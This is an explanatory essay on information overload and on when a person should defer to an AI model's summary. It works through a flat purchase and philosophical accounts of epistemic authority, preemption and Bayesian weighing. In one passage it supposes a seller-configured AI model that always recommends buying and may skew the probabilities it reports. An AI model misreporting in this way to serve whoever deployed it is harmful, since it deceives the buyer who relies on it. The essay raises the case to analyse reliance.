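# Critical thinking under information overload, and when to rely on machines that process information faster

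## What information overload is and what relying on a machine involves

Information overload occurs when a person receives more information than they can process in the time available. People complained of it long before computers, and they mostly coped by skimming, asking someone who had done the reading, or giving up. They can now also use AI language models, programs that take in text and write text in reply, to summarize a stack of documents in about a minute. They then have to decide how much to trust the summary.

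Suppose someone is buying a flat. At one in the afternoon, the seller's lawyer sends the lease, six years of minutes from the owners' meetings, the building's accounts and two roof surveys, about 400 pages in all. The seller wants an answer by five. The buyer gives the files to an AI model, which returns a one-page summary a minute later. According to the summary, the building's finances are sound and no large repairs are due.

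The buyer can accept the summary and sign, check parts of it against the documents, or put it aside and read as much of the documents as possible in four hours. A false statement may be easy to catch if the summary gives a page number to look up. An omission is much harder to catch because nothing in the summary points to it, and the only sure way to find one is to read all 400 pages, which the buyer doesn't have time to do. So the buyer has to decide how much to rely on the summary without being able to find out by five o'clock whether it is right.

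### Where the term comes from

In 1255 Vincent of Beauvais, a Dominican friar, complained of "the multitude of books, the shortness of time and the slipperiness of memory". Five centuries later Diderot predicted in the *Encyclopédie* that learning anything from books would one day be almost as hard as studying the universe directly. The phrase "information overload" is much newer. Management scholars were using it by 1962, the political scientist Bertram Gross used it in *The Managing of Organizations* (1964), and Alvin Toffler's bestseller *Future Shock* popularized it in 1970.

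Researchers in the 1960s described information overload with an upside-down U curve. Decisions improve as people get more information, up to the limit of what they can process, and then get worse. In 1999 Cheri Speier and colleagues similarly defined overload as input that exceeds processing capacity, with poorer decisions as the likely result, though experiments are needed to test whether decisions do get worse. In 2019 Peter Roetzel, who had reviewed the business research, widened the definition so that the load included complexity, repetition and contradiction as well as amount, and the limit could be a person's mental capacity or outside resources such as time and money.

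The wider definition is more useful for the flat buyer, who could be overloaded in ways that call for different kinds of help. With 400 pages and a free week, the problem would be too much information. The buyer could read everything and still miss how it fits together, because a remark in one year's minutes only matters in light of a line in another year's accounts. With forty pages and ten minutes, the problem would be too little time. The two roof surveys might total only six pages, but even with all afternoon to read them, the buyer could be stuck if one surveyor says the roof will last twenty years and the other says three.

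Fast machine reading is a fairly direct remedy for lack of time. A summary also reduces the amount to read, but it leaves things out. Neither does much about the conflict between the surveyors, except bring the buyer to it sooner. If the summary includes both opinions, the buyer still has to judge between them, but if it merely describes the roof as sound, it omits one surveyor's opinion, and the buyer may never learn that the surveyors disagreed.

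### How much a person can take in

The psychologist George Miller's classic estimate was that people can hold about seven items in working memory at once, give or take two. An "item" can be a large familiar chunk, so a property lawyer can presumably hold more information in seven items than a first-time buyer can. *Artificial Stupidity* lists the working-memory limit with several other bottlenecks, including the delay before a person can act on a second task while still busy with a first, and Hick's law, by which the time needed to choose grows with the uncertainty among the options.

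Brysbaert (2024), in *How many words do we read per minute*, pooled 190 studies with 18,573 participants and found that people silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute. The average for fiction was 260, because its words are shorter. Most adults read between 175 and 300 words a minute, according to UNESCO's account of these data. The flat buyer has 120,000 words to read, at 300 words a page, which would take about eight hours and 24 minutes at the average non-fiction speed. By five o'clock the buyer would have reached about page 190, assuming a lease is as easy to read as average non-fiction.

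A more general and more contested estimate puts human behaviour on the same scale as machines. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, argued that people take in, think and act at about 10 bits per second, whatever they are doing. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. To get a rate, one asks how uncertain an observer is about what a person will do in the next second. The measure of that uncertainty is the entropy

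$$H(A) = -\sum_i p(a_i)\log_2 p(a_i)$$

where $p(a_i)$ is the probability of each possible action. It is large when many actions are about equally likely. Some of this variety is just noise, so one subtracts the uncertainty that would remain for an observer who knew the task and everything leading up to that moment:

$$I = H(A) - H(A \mid C)$$

Here $C$ stands for that whole context. When someone performs without errors, the second term is zero.

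Typing is the simplest example. An advanced typist copying a manuscript manages 120 words a minute, or two a second. At five characters a word that makes ten keystrokes a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist works at 10 bits per second. (Typists depend on this predictability. They slow down sharply when they have to copy random letters.)

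Zheng and Meister looked for tasks that separate perceiving from moving, because finger speed might limit how fast people appear to process information. In blindfolded speedcubing, competitors study a scrambled Rubik's cube, then put on a blindfold and solve it. In one record solve, the inspection took about 5.5 seconds. The cube has roughly $2^{65}$ arrangements, so the competitor took in about 65 bits in that time, or 11.8 bits per second. A champion who memorised the order of a shuffled deck of cards in 12.74 seconds took in about 18 bits per second.

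The senses take in information far faster than people act on it. A single cone, one of the light-sensitive cells in the eye, can transmit about 270 bits per second, so the six million cones in one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion. That is around a hundred million times the 10 bits per second of behaviour, though the exact ratio is unreliable. *The restless brain* puts the flow of information out of the eye at only a million bits per second, a hundredth of the maximum that Zheng and Meister calculate for the optic nerve, and conscious awareness at 100 bits per second or less. On any of these figures, nearly everything that reaches the eye is lost before it can affect what a person does.

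The figure of 10 bits per second rounds off a fairly wide range. Zheng and Meister's table runs from about 5 bits per second for memorising binary digits to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects, and it puts reading English at 28 to 45. The flat buyer is reading, so 10 is too low for this case, although Brysbaert's slower average reading speed would lower the rate to about 20, again counting one bit per character.

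The estimate also depends on having a task that determines which differences count. In typing, pressing a different key changes the text and adds information, while pressing the same key harder adds none. Dancing and dreaming have no such criterion, and Zheng and Meister leave them out. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei called the findings "airtight" for conscious tasks but thought that counting unconscious processes such as walking could give much higher rates (*Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study estimating the human brain's information*, Case Western Reserve University, 2025). Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds*, a paper on connecting brains to computers, points out that all the measurements come from people acting through ordinary bodies, so they don't rule out a faster internal stream of plans or meanings that never becomes behaviour, though nobody knows how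 large that stream is.

For someone reading documents, Jiang's more important point is that a few words can call up a great deal of knowledge the reader already has. "The roof has three years left" is only a handful of bits, but it may decide the whole purchase for a buyer who knows what a new roof costs. The decision to buy or not is itself one bit at most. Bits per second therefore explain why people have to select from what reaches them, but not how well they judge what they have selected.

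A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. This limit, called the context window, is measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), the AI company Anthropic's page on a model it released in September 2026, gives a window of one million tokens, or roughly 555,000 words. A person reading at Brysbaert's average speed would need about 39 hours to read that much. Google's *Long context* lists windows of a million tokens or more for many of its Gemini models. The buyer's 400 pages would fill a little over a fifth of Claude's window, and feeding them in would cost about two dollars at Anthropic's listed price.

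A context window is an amount and 10 bits per second is a rate, so the two can't be compared directly. Even if all 400 pages fit in the window, the model may not give enough weight to the one paragraph about the roof.

### Trusting, relying and checking

Critical thinking means deliberately assessing claims, evidence and sources before accepting, rejecting or acting on them. A house buyer, for example, does some of this by asking who paid for each roof survey.

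Suspending judgment means declining to answer or believe either way because one does not know enough. A buyer who has seen only the summary might reasonably hold no opinion on how long the roof will last. The buyer can leave that question open indefinitely, but has only until five o'clock to sign and may lose the flat by not signing.

People who study how humans work with AI distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is the behaviour of acting on or believing what the machine produces. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on the subject and noted that a person may have to use a system they think little of. For example, a buyer who is short of time may rely on a machine's summary to sign a contract despite having very little trust in it.

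Over-reliance is accepting a machine's output when it is wrong. The buyer over-relies by believing the summary's claim that no repairs are due, when the owners voted last spring to replace the lift. Under-reliance is rejecting the output when it is right. The buyer under-relies by pulling out for fear of debts when the summary correctly describes the building as free of debt. Applying either label requires knowing whether the machine was right. The buyer doesn't know this at the time, so an experimenter with an answer key can apply the labels much more easily than anyone in the buyer's position.

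Raees and Papangelis adopt a stricter standard from earlier work, "appropriate reliance", which is the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. By this standard, someone who follows a highly accurate system every time is merely complying, however good the results. That seems a little harsh on people who can't tell good advice from bad. If the system is right far more often than they would be, following it every time may be their best option.

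Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches how often one is right. If a model marks a hundred statements about the documents as 90 per cent certain and about ninety are true, it is well calibrated at that level. Good calibration would be very useful to the buyer, who has little time for checking, because it shows where to check. People can be well or badly calibrated too, and a buyer who feels sure of having understood the accounts may be mistaken.

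Cognitive offloading is handing a defined mental task to an outside aid, such as a list or a calculator, while keeping control of the judgment. For example, the buyer has the model find every mention of the roof, with page numbers, and then reads those pages. Cognitive surrender is Shaw and Nave's term for adopting an AI's answer as one's own with little or no scrutiny. The buyer surrenders if they ask the model whether to buy the flat, get a yes, and buy it. Surrender is different from over-reliance, since the answer may have been correct. A person can also over-rely after careful thought, by checking three statements closely and missing the error in a fourth.

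### Four views

If the more accurate judge should decide, the buyer should ask whether the model gets documents like these right more often than a hurried layperson would, and if so, accept its verdict even when their own impression differs. Someone who treats a machine's answer as one piece of evidence among others would give the summary some weight, possibly a lot, and combine it with what the buyer noticed on a visit to the building. If person and machine think as one system, the buyer should ask how well the two work through the papers together, and it makes little sense to ask which should defer. Those who hold that people should take in less would say the buyer shouldn't be looking for a faster way through 400 pages, because perhaps only thirty of them bear on the decision.

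## The view that the more accurate judge should decide

People hold most of their beliefs without having seen the evidence for them. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, gave as examples his own beliefs that smoking causes lung cancer, that his car kept stalling because the carburettor needed rebuilding, and that nuclear power plants weren't safe enough. He could imagine gathering the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them.

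According to Hardwig, when patients believe a doctor, their evidence is about the doctor. They have reason to think the doctor has made the necessary inquiries, though they may be unable to repeat those inquiries, judge their quality, or even understand the results. Hardwig himself believed relativity physics after a "desperate and losing struggle with freshman calculus", and thought he might never be able to check it, however hard he worked.

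Experts depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig describes a particle physics experiment that led to an article with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, and 40 physicists and technicians then spent about 60 person-years analysing a third of it. Many of the authors wouldn't have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number in the article.

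Hardwig concluded that it is sometimes rational to refuse to think for yourself. Someone who insisted on working everything out alone would have cruder and less reliable beliefs than someone who relied on experts. A patient, for example, shouldn't make their own diagnosis, even after reading up on the problem. The patient can raise an objection, but only someone with the doctor's training can tell whether it is a good one. The patient can also ask other doctors about this one, but that means relying on more doctors.

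The flat buyer is in this position even before using a machine. Someone who read all 400 pages would still have to take a surveyor's word about the roof. If it makes sense to rely on a surveyor who knows more about roofs, it may also make sense to rely on a machine that is better at reading leases.

### The track-record argument

The philosopher Joseph Raz argued for deferring to political authorities, and Linda Zagzebski later applied his argument to beliefs. Jäger (2022), in *Epistemic Authority*, calls it the track-record argument. Suppose a source is right more often than you are about some kind of question. If you always adopt its answer, you will be wrong only as often as it is, but you will probably be wrong more often if you sometimes overrule it because your own opinion seems better.

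Suppose the buyer has a hundred yes-or-no questions about the documents, such as whether the lease allows pets. The machine gets 90 per cent of such questions right, and the buyer, reading in a hurry, gets 70 per cent. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so the buyer is no more likely to slip on a question that the machine gets wrong than on any other. On average, the hundred questions divide up like this:

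| | Buyer right | Buyer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Machine right | 63 | 27 |
| Machine wrong | 7 | 3 |

The two disagree on 34 questions. The machine is right on 27 of them, or about 79 per cent. A buyer who knows nothing else about these questions should therefore side with the machine on all 34.

It is tempting to side with the machine on only about four in five, since the buyer is right on the rest. But the buyer doesn't know which ones those are. If the buyer overrules the machine in a fraction $f$ of their disagreements, chosen blindly, the share of right answers is

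$$0.63 + 0.27(1-f) + 0.07f = 0.90 - 0.20f$$

Overruling the machine one time in five lowers accuracy from 90 to 86 per cent, and overruling it every time lowers accuracy to the buyer's own 70 per cent.

This works even if the errors aren't independent. The questions that both get right count equally towards the machine's 90 and the buyer's 70, so the machine alone is always right on 20 more questions than the buyer alone. Depending on how the errors overlap, the machine is right in 75 to 100 per cent of disagreements.

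It matters that the buyer has no further information. A buyer who has stood on the balcony should not accept a machine's statement that the flat has no balcony. Whatever their average accuracy, the buyer is more than 90 per cent reliable on that question, so by the same argument the buyer should decide it.

### Preemption

An epistemic authority is a person or system in a much better position than you to find the truth about some subject. Jäger says we wouldn't normally treat someone who is right 80 per cent of the time as an authority for someone who is right 78 per cent of the time, although the track-record argument favours deferring even then.

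Preemption is the view that an authority's verdict should replace your own reasons instead of being added to them. Zagzebski describes the authority's belief as a reason that "replaces my other reasons relevant to believing p", where p is what the authority believes. Jäger divides this into two demands. The first is that you adopt the authority's view when you learn that it differs from yours. The second is that you stop basing your belief on your own reasons and base it on the fact that the authority holds it. This applies to degrees of confidence as well as to plain belief, so if the authority is 90 per cent sure, you should be too.

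You can still remember your own reasons after replacing them with an authority's verdict. A buyer who thought the service charge looked high can keep thinking so and mention it to the lawyer, but shouldn't count it against an authority's verdict that the accounts are in order. Defenders of preemption say an expert has usually considered a layperson's reasons already, so a layperson who adds them again counts them twice.

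The arithmetic supports adopting the machine's answer better than it supports discarding one's own reasons. When the buyer and the machine agree, they are right on 63 questions out of 66, or about 95 per cent. When they disagree, the machine is right 79 per cent of the time. The buyer should follow the machine in both cases but be more confident when they agree, which requires the buyer to keep track of their own opinion. The buyer's agreement would add nothing if the machine's confidence already took account of everything the buyer knew. That is plausible for the wording of the lease, which the machine has read, but much less plausible for a smell of damp in the hallway, and critics of preemption emphasize cases like the smell.

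Preemption still allows people to reject some of what an authority tells them. If a doctor who has always given sensible advice suddenly prescribes 4,000 pills a day, the patient should stop treating that doctor as an authority. In *Preemptive Authority*, Grundmann defends preemption against the challenge posed by such outrageous expert judgments. As Jäger describes Grundmann's account, laypeople shouldn't use their own reasons about the subject itself, but they can always use reasons that don't depend on knowing it. They can notice that other authorities disagree, that the expert has made a mistake in logic, or that the claim has false implications in another field. The flat buyer could use the first two without knowing about building finance, for instance if the summary's total for the repair fund doesn't match the figures it lists.

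Direct observation is another exception. Constantin and Grundmann imagine an astronomer who predicts that a comet will be visible to the naked eye on a certain night. A layperson looks up at a clear sky that night and can't see it. Constantin and Grundmann agree that the layperson may rely on their own eyes, because a question that the layperson can settle at least as well as the astronomer no longer falls within the astronomer's authority. The balcony example is a case of the same kind.

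The view is less helpful when authorities disagree, as the buyer's two roof surveyors do. Hardwig granted that a layperson who can't rank the experts has no rational way to choose between them, and should suspend judgment or, if that is impossible, accept that the choice won't be rational.

### Whether a machine can be an authority

Philosophers wrote most of this about people. On the usual account, an authority knows or understands far more than a novice, and many philosophers deny that a language model knows or understands anything, since it has no beliefs. Mizrahi (2025), in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, summarises Rico Hauswald's observation that people nevertheless stand in much the same relation to these models as novices do to experts. Hauswald saw three ways to resolve the tension: deny that the models are authorities, grant that they have beliefs, or change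 the account of authority so that it doesn't require beliefs. He chose the third. On his account, deferring to a language model means treating its output as a sign of what is true, strong enough for the user to believe what it suggests. The output deserves this only if it is reliably connected to the truth.

In *Experts or Authorities?*, Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024) argue instead that AI systems can't have genuine expertise because they lack understanding. Mizrahi would also deny that they are experts, because they produce "bullshit" and because nobody can hold them responsible for what they produce.

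Much of this dispute is about a word and doesn't affect the buyer's decision. People trust a thermometer without thinking it understands heat, and the track-record argument requires only a source that is right more often. Mizrahi's complaint about bullshit does affect the decision, because if it means that the outputs have no reliable connection to the truth, there is no track record to appeal to. Responsibility matters too, because a buyer may have some recourse against a careless surveyor and none against the machine. That makes the machine's mistakes more expensive, though it doesn't make them more frequent.

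Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, applies preemption to machines, so that the user should treat the output of a recognised artificial authority, at a given time and within its domain, as a reason that replaces the user's own reasons for or against the claim. Lange rejects this view but sets out its attractions fairly. In narrow fields, some AI systems are more accurate than human experts. They don't get tired, can be more consistent, and can improve much faster than a person, who needs years to build expertise. The idea of deferring to something that lacks understanding is also not new, since psychologists were comparing simple statistical formulas with trained experts long before language models existed.

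Lange thinks preemption is most compelling for a layperson who has no initial opinion, or whose reasons conflict. The flat buyer fits this description fairly well at one in the afternoon, before opening the files. The buyer has no view yet on whether the building's accounts are sound, so the machine's verdict has no opinion to replace.

### Deferring as handing over decisions

A source can give a probability instead of a yes or no. If a model reports a 20 per cent chance that the roof will need replacing within five years, it is less obvious what deferring to it means. In *Deference Done Better*, Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) say that you defer to a source when you would rather make any decision using its probabilities than your own. They compare this to giving someone power of attorney.

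A more traditional answer is a principle called Reflection. If $\pi$ stands for your probabilities and $P$ for the expert's, whatever they turn out to be, it requires that

$$\pi(\cdot \mid P = \rho) = \rho$$

Supposing the expert's probabilities are $\rho$, yours should be $\rho$ as well. For example, if a weather forecaster gives a 70 per cent chance of rain, you should too.

Reflection fails when the expert is unsure of being the expert. Dorst and colleagues show this with an example, adapted here to the roof. The buyer thinks the roof is either sound or failing, with equal probability. The expert is 90 per cent confident that the roof is sound if it is sound, and 20 per cent confident that it is sound if it is failing. The buyer knows all this, but not which of the two estimates the expert has made.

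The expert is not entirely sure either. Suppose the roof is sound, and the expert gives a 10 per cent chance that it is failing. If it were failing, the expert estimate would be 20 per cent. So the expert is only 90 per cent confident that its own estimate of 10 per cent is the one that deserves deference.

Suppose the buyer learns that the expert's estimate is 90 per cent. Under Reflection, the buyer should then be 90 per cent confident that the roof is sound. But the expert gives that estimate only if the roof is sound, so the buyer should be certain that it is. Dorst and colleagues show that this conflict is general. If you suppose that $\rho$ is the expert's opinion, you must be certain that it is, but an expert who doubts itself is unsure that $\rho$ is its opinion. So nobody can satisfy Reflection while leaving open that the expert has such doubts.

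That result is strange, because the buyer has good reason to defer to the expert. Whether the roof is sound or failing, the expert's probability is closer to the truth than the buyer's 50 per cent. Suppose the buyer has to bet on the roof's condition, winning one pound for a correct guess and losing one for a wrong guess. Without the expert, the buyer expects to break even. With the expert's probabilities, the buyer would guess correctly and win every time.

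One popular repair, New Reflection, requires you to adopt the opinion the expert would hold after learning which opinion is the expert's. This removes the contradiction but still allows deference to misleading sources. For example, a source might put the chance that a roof is sound at 20 per cent when it is sound and 80 per cent when it is failing. The buyer could satisfy New Reflection while deferring to this source, although anyone who bet on its advice would lose every time.

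Dorst and colleagues propose a principle called Total Trust:

$$E_\pi(X \mid E(X) \ge t) \ge t$$

Here $X$ is any quantity, such as next year's repair bill, $E(X)$ is the expert's estimate of it, and $E_\pi$ is yours. If you learn that the expert's estimate is at least some threshold $t$, your own estimate should be at least $t$ too. For example, if the buyer learns that the expert expects a repair bill of £5,000 or more, the buyer should also expect £5,000 or more. The buyer doesn't have to match the expert's figure exactly, which leaves room for an expert who has doubts.

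In the roof example, suppose the buyer learns that the expert's probability of a sound roof is at least 60 per cent. That happens only if the roof is sound, so the buyer's probability rises to 100 per cent, which is above 60. With a threshold of 10 per cent, the buyer learns nothing, because both possible estimates are higher than that, and the buyer's probability stays at 50 per cent, which is above 10. The source that always points the wrong way fails the test, because when its probability of a sound roof is at least 60 per cent, the buyer should be certain that the roof is failing.

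The principle has to cover quantities as well as statements that are true or false. Dorst conjectured in an earlier paper that a version covering only statements would be enough, but the new paper gives a counterexample with three possibilities. In it, the buyer trusts the expert about every statement, but the expert would always take a bet that pays 29, −3 or −13, depending on which possibility is true. By the buyer's own probabilities, that bet loses 0.26 on average.

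### Accuracy and what it has to cover

A scoring rule measures accuracy by giving a stated probability a penalty once the truth is known. The Brier score, for instance, is the squared difference between the probability and the truth, which counts as 1 if the thing happened and 0 if it didn't. In the roof example, the expert's penalty is 0.01 if the roof is sound and 0.04 if it is failing, while the buyer's 50 per cent gets a penalty of 0.25 either way.

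A scoring rule is proper if you can expect the lowest penalty by stating the probability you believe. The Brier score, which squares the distance between the stated probability and the outcome, is proper. Without the squaring it would not be, because someone who is 70 per cent sure would expect a lower penalty from saying 100 per cent.

Dorst and colleagues prove that, if the number of possibilities is finite, Total Trust is equivalent to preferring the expert's probabilities to your own for every decision. Both are also equivalent to expecting the expert to be at least as accurate as you on every reasonable measure, meaning every proper scoring rule. So on this account, if you let the more accurate judge form your opinions, you also let it make your decisions.

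A higher rate of correct answers is not enough to show that a judge should decide, because some mistakes are more harmful than others. Suppose that ten buildings in a hundred have large repairs coming, and that a machine reports "no large repairs" for every building. It is right 90 per cent of the time. A buyer who spots seven of the ten bad buildings and correctly clears 63 of the 90 good ones is right only 70 per cent of the time. But if missing a large repair costs £20,000 and walking away from a good flat costs £1,000, the machine's errors cost £200,000 over the hundred buildings and the buyer's cost £87,000. The buyer would be foolish to let the machine decide, even though it is right more often. The argument from track record is safe when all mistakes are about equally harmful; otherwise one has to know which mistakes the source makes.

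Few sources deserve deference about everything. Dorst and colleagues note that people defer to a weather forecaster about tomorrow's weather but not about whether to throw out old bananas. Similarly, a person can defer to a machine about what the lease contains and still judge for themselves whether the flat is worth the price.

### When the source has other interests

Giving someone power of attorney is dangerous if they want something different from you. Dorst and colleagues avoid this problem by taking only probabilities from the expert and using the value each option has for the person deferring. Their theorem therefore doesn't support deferring to an adviser who pursues some other goal, however well informed.

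Suppose the seller's agent runs an AI model that can predict exactly which roofs are about to fail, but has set it up to close sales, so it always recommends buying. Its recommendations are useless to the buyer because they are the same for good roofs and bad ones. The buyer should still defer completely to the model's probabilities if they could see them. A buyer who has reason to trust those probabilities can ask for them and decide alone whether to buy.

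That no longer helps if the model also skews the probabilities it reports. Hardwig said laypeople could refuse to defer to an expert who has a stake in the outcome, is lying, or is covering for colleagues. He thought such suspicions mattered more for laypeople than for fellow experts, who can test a biased colleague's arguments themselves. The flat buyer cannot test the model's arguments by five o'clock.

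Lange lists freedom from social and economic pressure among the attractions of AI. A model has no career to protect, but the company that built it and the person who wrote its instructions may both want something from the buyer. A good score on neutral test questions doesn't show that the model reports accurately when the person who wrote its instructions gains from a sale. To judge that, the buyer would need its record in cases where the truth would have cost that person money.

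## The view that a machine's answer is one piece of evidence among others

On the total evidence view, an authority's verdict is a strong reason to be weighed together with your own. Someone buying a flat who smelled damp in the hallway would still treat the smell as evidence after the machine reported that the building was sound, though it might be weak evidence. Defenders of this view agree with preemptionists that people should usually end up believing what a better-informed source tells them, but disagree about what people should do with everything else they know.

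Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, compares experts to witnesses at a trial. Jurors often hear one expert for the prosecution and another for the defence, then reach a verdict on all the evidence. If they had to adopt whatever an expert told them, there would be little point in having a jury. Lackey thinks people should always treat experts as advisers, and that an adviser should be able to give reasons and answer questions. In one of Lackey's examples, an oncologist tells a patient that he has pancreatic cancer, which she knows only because a competent colleague has just told her. Lackey thinks she is in no position to announce the diagnosis, because she can't answer the patient's questions about it.

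Jäger is more moderate and accepts that preemption may be appropriate for someone who is clueless about a subject and knows that the authority is highly reliable. But he worries that authorities don't know everything. He retells a story by Bocheński, who as a trainee pilot carefully planned a long flight at 9,500 feet. His instructor, who knew the route by heart, called the plan nonsense and told him to fly at 5,500 feet by a different route, without explaining why. Bocheński obeyed, but he may have had good reasons for his plan that the instructor never considered.

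### Whether weighing costs accuracy

According to the track-record argument, anyone who weighs a better source against their own opinion will make more mistakes than someone who always follows it. Zagzebski supports this with experiments in which a green light flashes 75 per cent of the time and a red light the rest. Rats learn to predict green every time and are right 75 per cent of the time. People tend to predict green on only three quarters of occasions, which makes them right

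$$0.75 \times 0.75 + 0.25 \times 0.25 = 0.625$$

or 62.5 per cent of the time. Lackey replies that people could match the rats without discarding any reasons. They would only have to give the known frequency so much weight that it always beat their hunches.

Lackey adds that some policies do better than always following the authority, such as following it except when you are certain it is wrong. In the earlier example of a hundred questions, the machine was right on 90, and the buyer and the machine disagreed on 34. Suppose the buyer feels certain on four of those 34 and overrules the machine only there. The score rises from 90 to 92 if the buyer is right on three of the four, but falls to 88 if the buyer is right on only one. Overruling the machine therefore helps only if the buyer is right more than half the time. Since the buyer is right on just seven of the 34 disagreements, the buyer's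 feeling of certainty has to be a very good guide to which seven.

### Weighing an answer in odds

Suppose the buyer has no idea at first whether the building has large repairs coming, so the odds are even. A well-calibrated machine reads the files and gives odds of 9 to 1 against large repairs, which is a 90 per cent probability that none are coming. Then a neighbour complains to the buyer about the coming bill for a new roof. If buyers hear such complaints twelve times as often in buildings with large repairs coming as in buildings without, the complaint favours large repairs by 12 to 1.

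If the complaint is independent of everything the machine used, the buyer can multiply:

$$\frac{9}{1} \times \frac{1}{12} = \frac{3}{4}$$

The odds are now 3 to 4, so the probability that no large repairs are coming has dropped to about 43 per cent. The neighbour's evidence outweighs the machine's answer, even though the machine is usually right.

Now suppose that the neighbour was complaining about a vote recorded in the minutes, and that the machine's answer already reflected that vote. The machine still gave odds of 9 to 1, so the other evidence in the files must have favoured the building by 108 to 1, since 108 divided by 12 is 9. Perhaps later minutes show that the owners have already paid for the roof. The buyer should stay at 9 to 1, because multiplying by one twelfth again would count the vote twice.

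The buyer may not know which of these has happened. If $q$ is the probability that the machine took the complaint's substance into account, the probability that no large repairs are coming is

$$0.90q + 0.43(1-q)$$

This is above 50 per cent whenever $q$ is more than about 15 per cent. So the buyer would have to be roughly 85 per cent sure that the machine had missed the evidence before that evidence changed the conclusion. It is much easier to search the minutes for the vote, or to tell the machine what the neighbour said and ask again, which is one of the options Lange suggests.

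Jäger doubts that double counting is much of a problem. Suppose the buyer thinks the building is sound because it has a large repair fund, and the machine reaches the same conclusion, partly because of the same fund. Jäger points out that "the fund is large" and "the machine concluded this partly because the fund is large" are different reasons, and sees no obvious obstacle to adding them together. But the two reasons overlap as evidence. If the machine gave the fund its proper weight, its probability already reflects all the evidence the fund provides.

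Keeping the fund in mind is still worthwhile, because it remains a reason to think the building is sound if the buyer later learns that the machine garbled half the files. Jäger also reports the philosopher Katherine Dormandy's argument that an authority's belief together with a reason of one's own often supports a conclusion better than the authority's belief alone. That seems right when the authority may have missed the reason or given it too little weight.

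### Three objections to replacing your reasons with a machine's

Lange argues that three familiar objections to preemption become stronger when the authority is an AI system. One objection is that people will defer uncritically. Users can't see how the system reached its answer, but they can see that it is usually right, so they may assume it has already considered whatever they know. Lange thinks people find it easier to notice that a human expert is fallible.

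Grundmann has a good reply to this. On his version of preemption, an expert's verdict displaces your reasons about the subject only if you have no reason to believe that the expert lacked your evidence, that the expert relied on considerations from outside the field, or that the evidence allows more than one rational answer. The smell of damp was never in the files, so the buyer may still treat it as evidence. The buyer is even better placed to know what evidence the machine had than a patient is to know what a doctor considered, since the buyer chose which files to upload. But the machine may have given too little weight to the right paragraph in those files.

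Another objection is that preemption can trap people with a bad source. Lackey describes someone raised among white supremacists, who judges by the group's own standards that its teachings are reliable. Once this person treats those teachings as authoritative, preemption means giving no weight to the evidence against them. Lange thinks AI makes this worse because it can also shape what people see and shows no hesitation or self-doubt that might put them on their guard. The point about hesitation applies more to a system that only labels X-rays than to a language model, which can write that it is unsure, though it may not do so in the right places.

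Jäger answers that an authority must actually be in a better position to know, so the leaders of a racist group have no authority. This rescues the theory, but as Jäger admits, it doesn't help people who have picked the wrong source. They could still use the independent signs of trouble that Grundmann allows, if they come across any. But weighing the evidence isn't much safer for people in this position, because if they have only ever heard one side, they have only that side's evidence to weigh.

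The remaining objection is that people give up their own grounds for belief. Lange's example is a doctor who adopts an AI system's diagnosis without knowing which features of the case it weighed most heavily. The doctor has set aside medical reasons without receiving any in exchange. Lackey adds that if the authority is later discredited, someone who relied on it completely may have little evidence left, because they saw no need to collect any.

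On Grundmann's view, displaced reasons are only set aside, so a doctor who loses faith in the system can presumably go back to them. But this works only for reasons the person already has. A buyer who stopped reading at page 20 because the machine had answered the question has no reasons from the other 380 pages to go back to. A buyer who treated the machine's answer as one piece of evidence, but gave it heavy weight, would probably have stopped reading too.

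### Lange's rule

Lange proposes that people defer by default to an AI system they have good grounds to regard as an authority, but withhold or reconsider that deference in four situations. The table compares these situations with what Grundmann's careful version of preemption would allow.

| Lange withholds deference when | Under careful preemption |
|---|---|
| The question lies outside the domain in which the system has proved itself | The system has no authority over the question |
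| Evidence suggests systematic bias or recurring errors | The user may act on this, if they can detect it without relying on their own view of the subject |
| A comparably reliable person or AI system disagrees | The user may act on the disagreement |
| The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider | The user may go on using those reasons |

In practice Lange's view is very close to preemptionism. When none of the four conditions holds, Lange's user defers, as a preemptionist would. This is a little odd, because Lange also says that users should always combine the system's output with their own reasons. If the buyer's bad feeling about the accounts comes entirely from figures that the machine has also read, then under Lange's rule that feeling has no effect on what the buyer should believe.

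Lange's and Grundmann's rules still differ over recurring errors. Suppose the buyer reads three clauses of the lease and thinks the machine has misunderstood all of them. Under Lange's rule, this looks like evidence of recurring error. Under Grundmann's, the buyer first has to ask who is better at reading such clauses, since the three mistakes may be the buyer's own. The buyer can read a "no pets" clause as well as anyone, but the machine may well be better at reading one that divides the service charge between leaseholders by a formula.

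Grundmann and Lackey disagree more about answers that seem absurd. If a trusted pastor says that women are morally inferior to men, Lackey thinks the listener's large body of contrary evidence should outweigh the pastor's word. Grundmann replies that a strong impression of falsehood is not in itself a reason to reject an expert's claim. His example is a rope tied tightly around the equator. If someone adds 12 metres to the rope and spaces it evenly above the ground, most people expect the gap to be close to zero. It is 12 metres divided by $2\pi$, or about 1.9 metres, whatever the size of the planet. A layperson who weighed that intuition against a mathematician's answer, giving it as much weight as it seemed to deserve, would get this wrong.

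Someone who favours weighing the machine's answer against other evidence can say that intuitions about geometry deserve less weight than a lifetime's experience with people. That is sensible advice, but it requires people to know which of their impressions are reliable. Lackey also quotes Paulina Sliwa's warning that further reflection lets a biased person rationalise away unwelcome advice. For example, a buyer who has fallen in love with a flat can easily think of something the machine might have overlooked.

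Lange thinks few current AI systems meet the standard for deference. A system would need sustained accuracy in its domain, a way to keep checking its reliability, and a way for users to notice when one of the four conditions applies. Narrow systems for reading medical images come close, if they have passed rigorous clinical tests and doctors can question odd results. A general language model doesn't qualify just because it is very capable. Unless someone has measured how well it reads leases and building accounts, the buyer's question lies outside its proven domain and Lange's default doesn't apply. The buyer then has to decide how much weight to give the answer, without guidance from Lange's rule.

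### Whether an AI system is an authority at all

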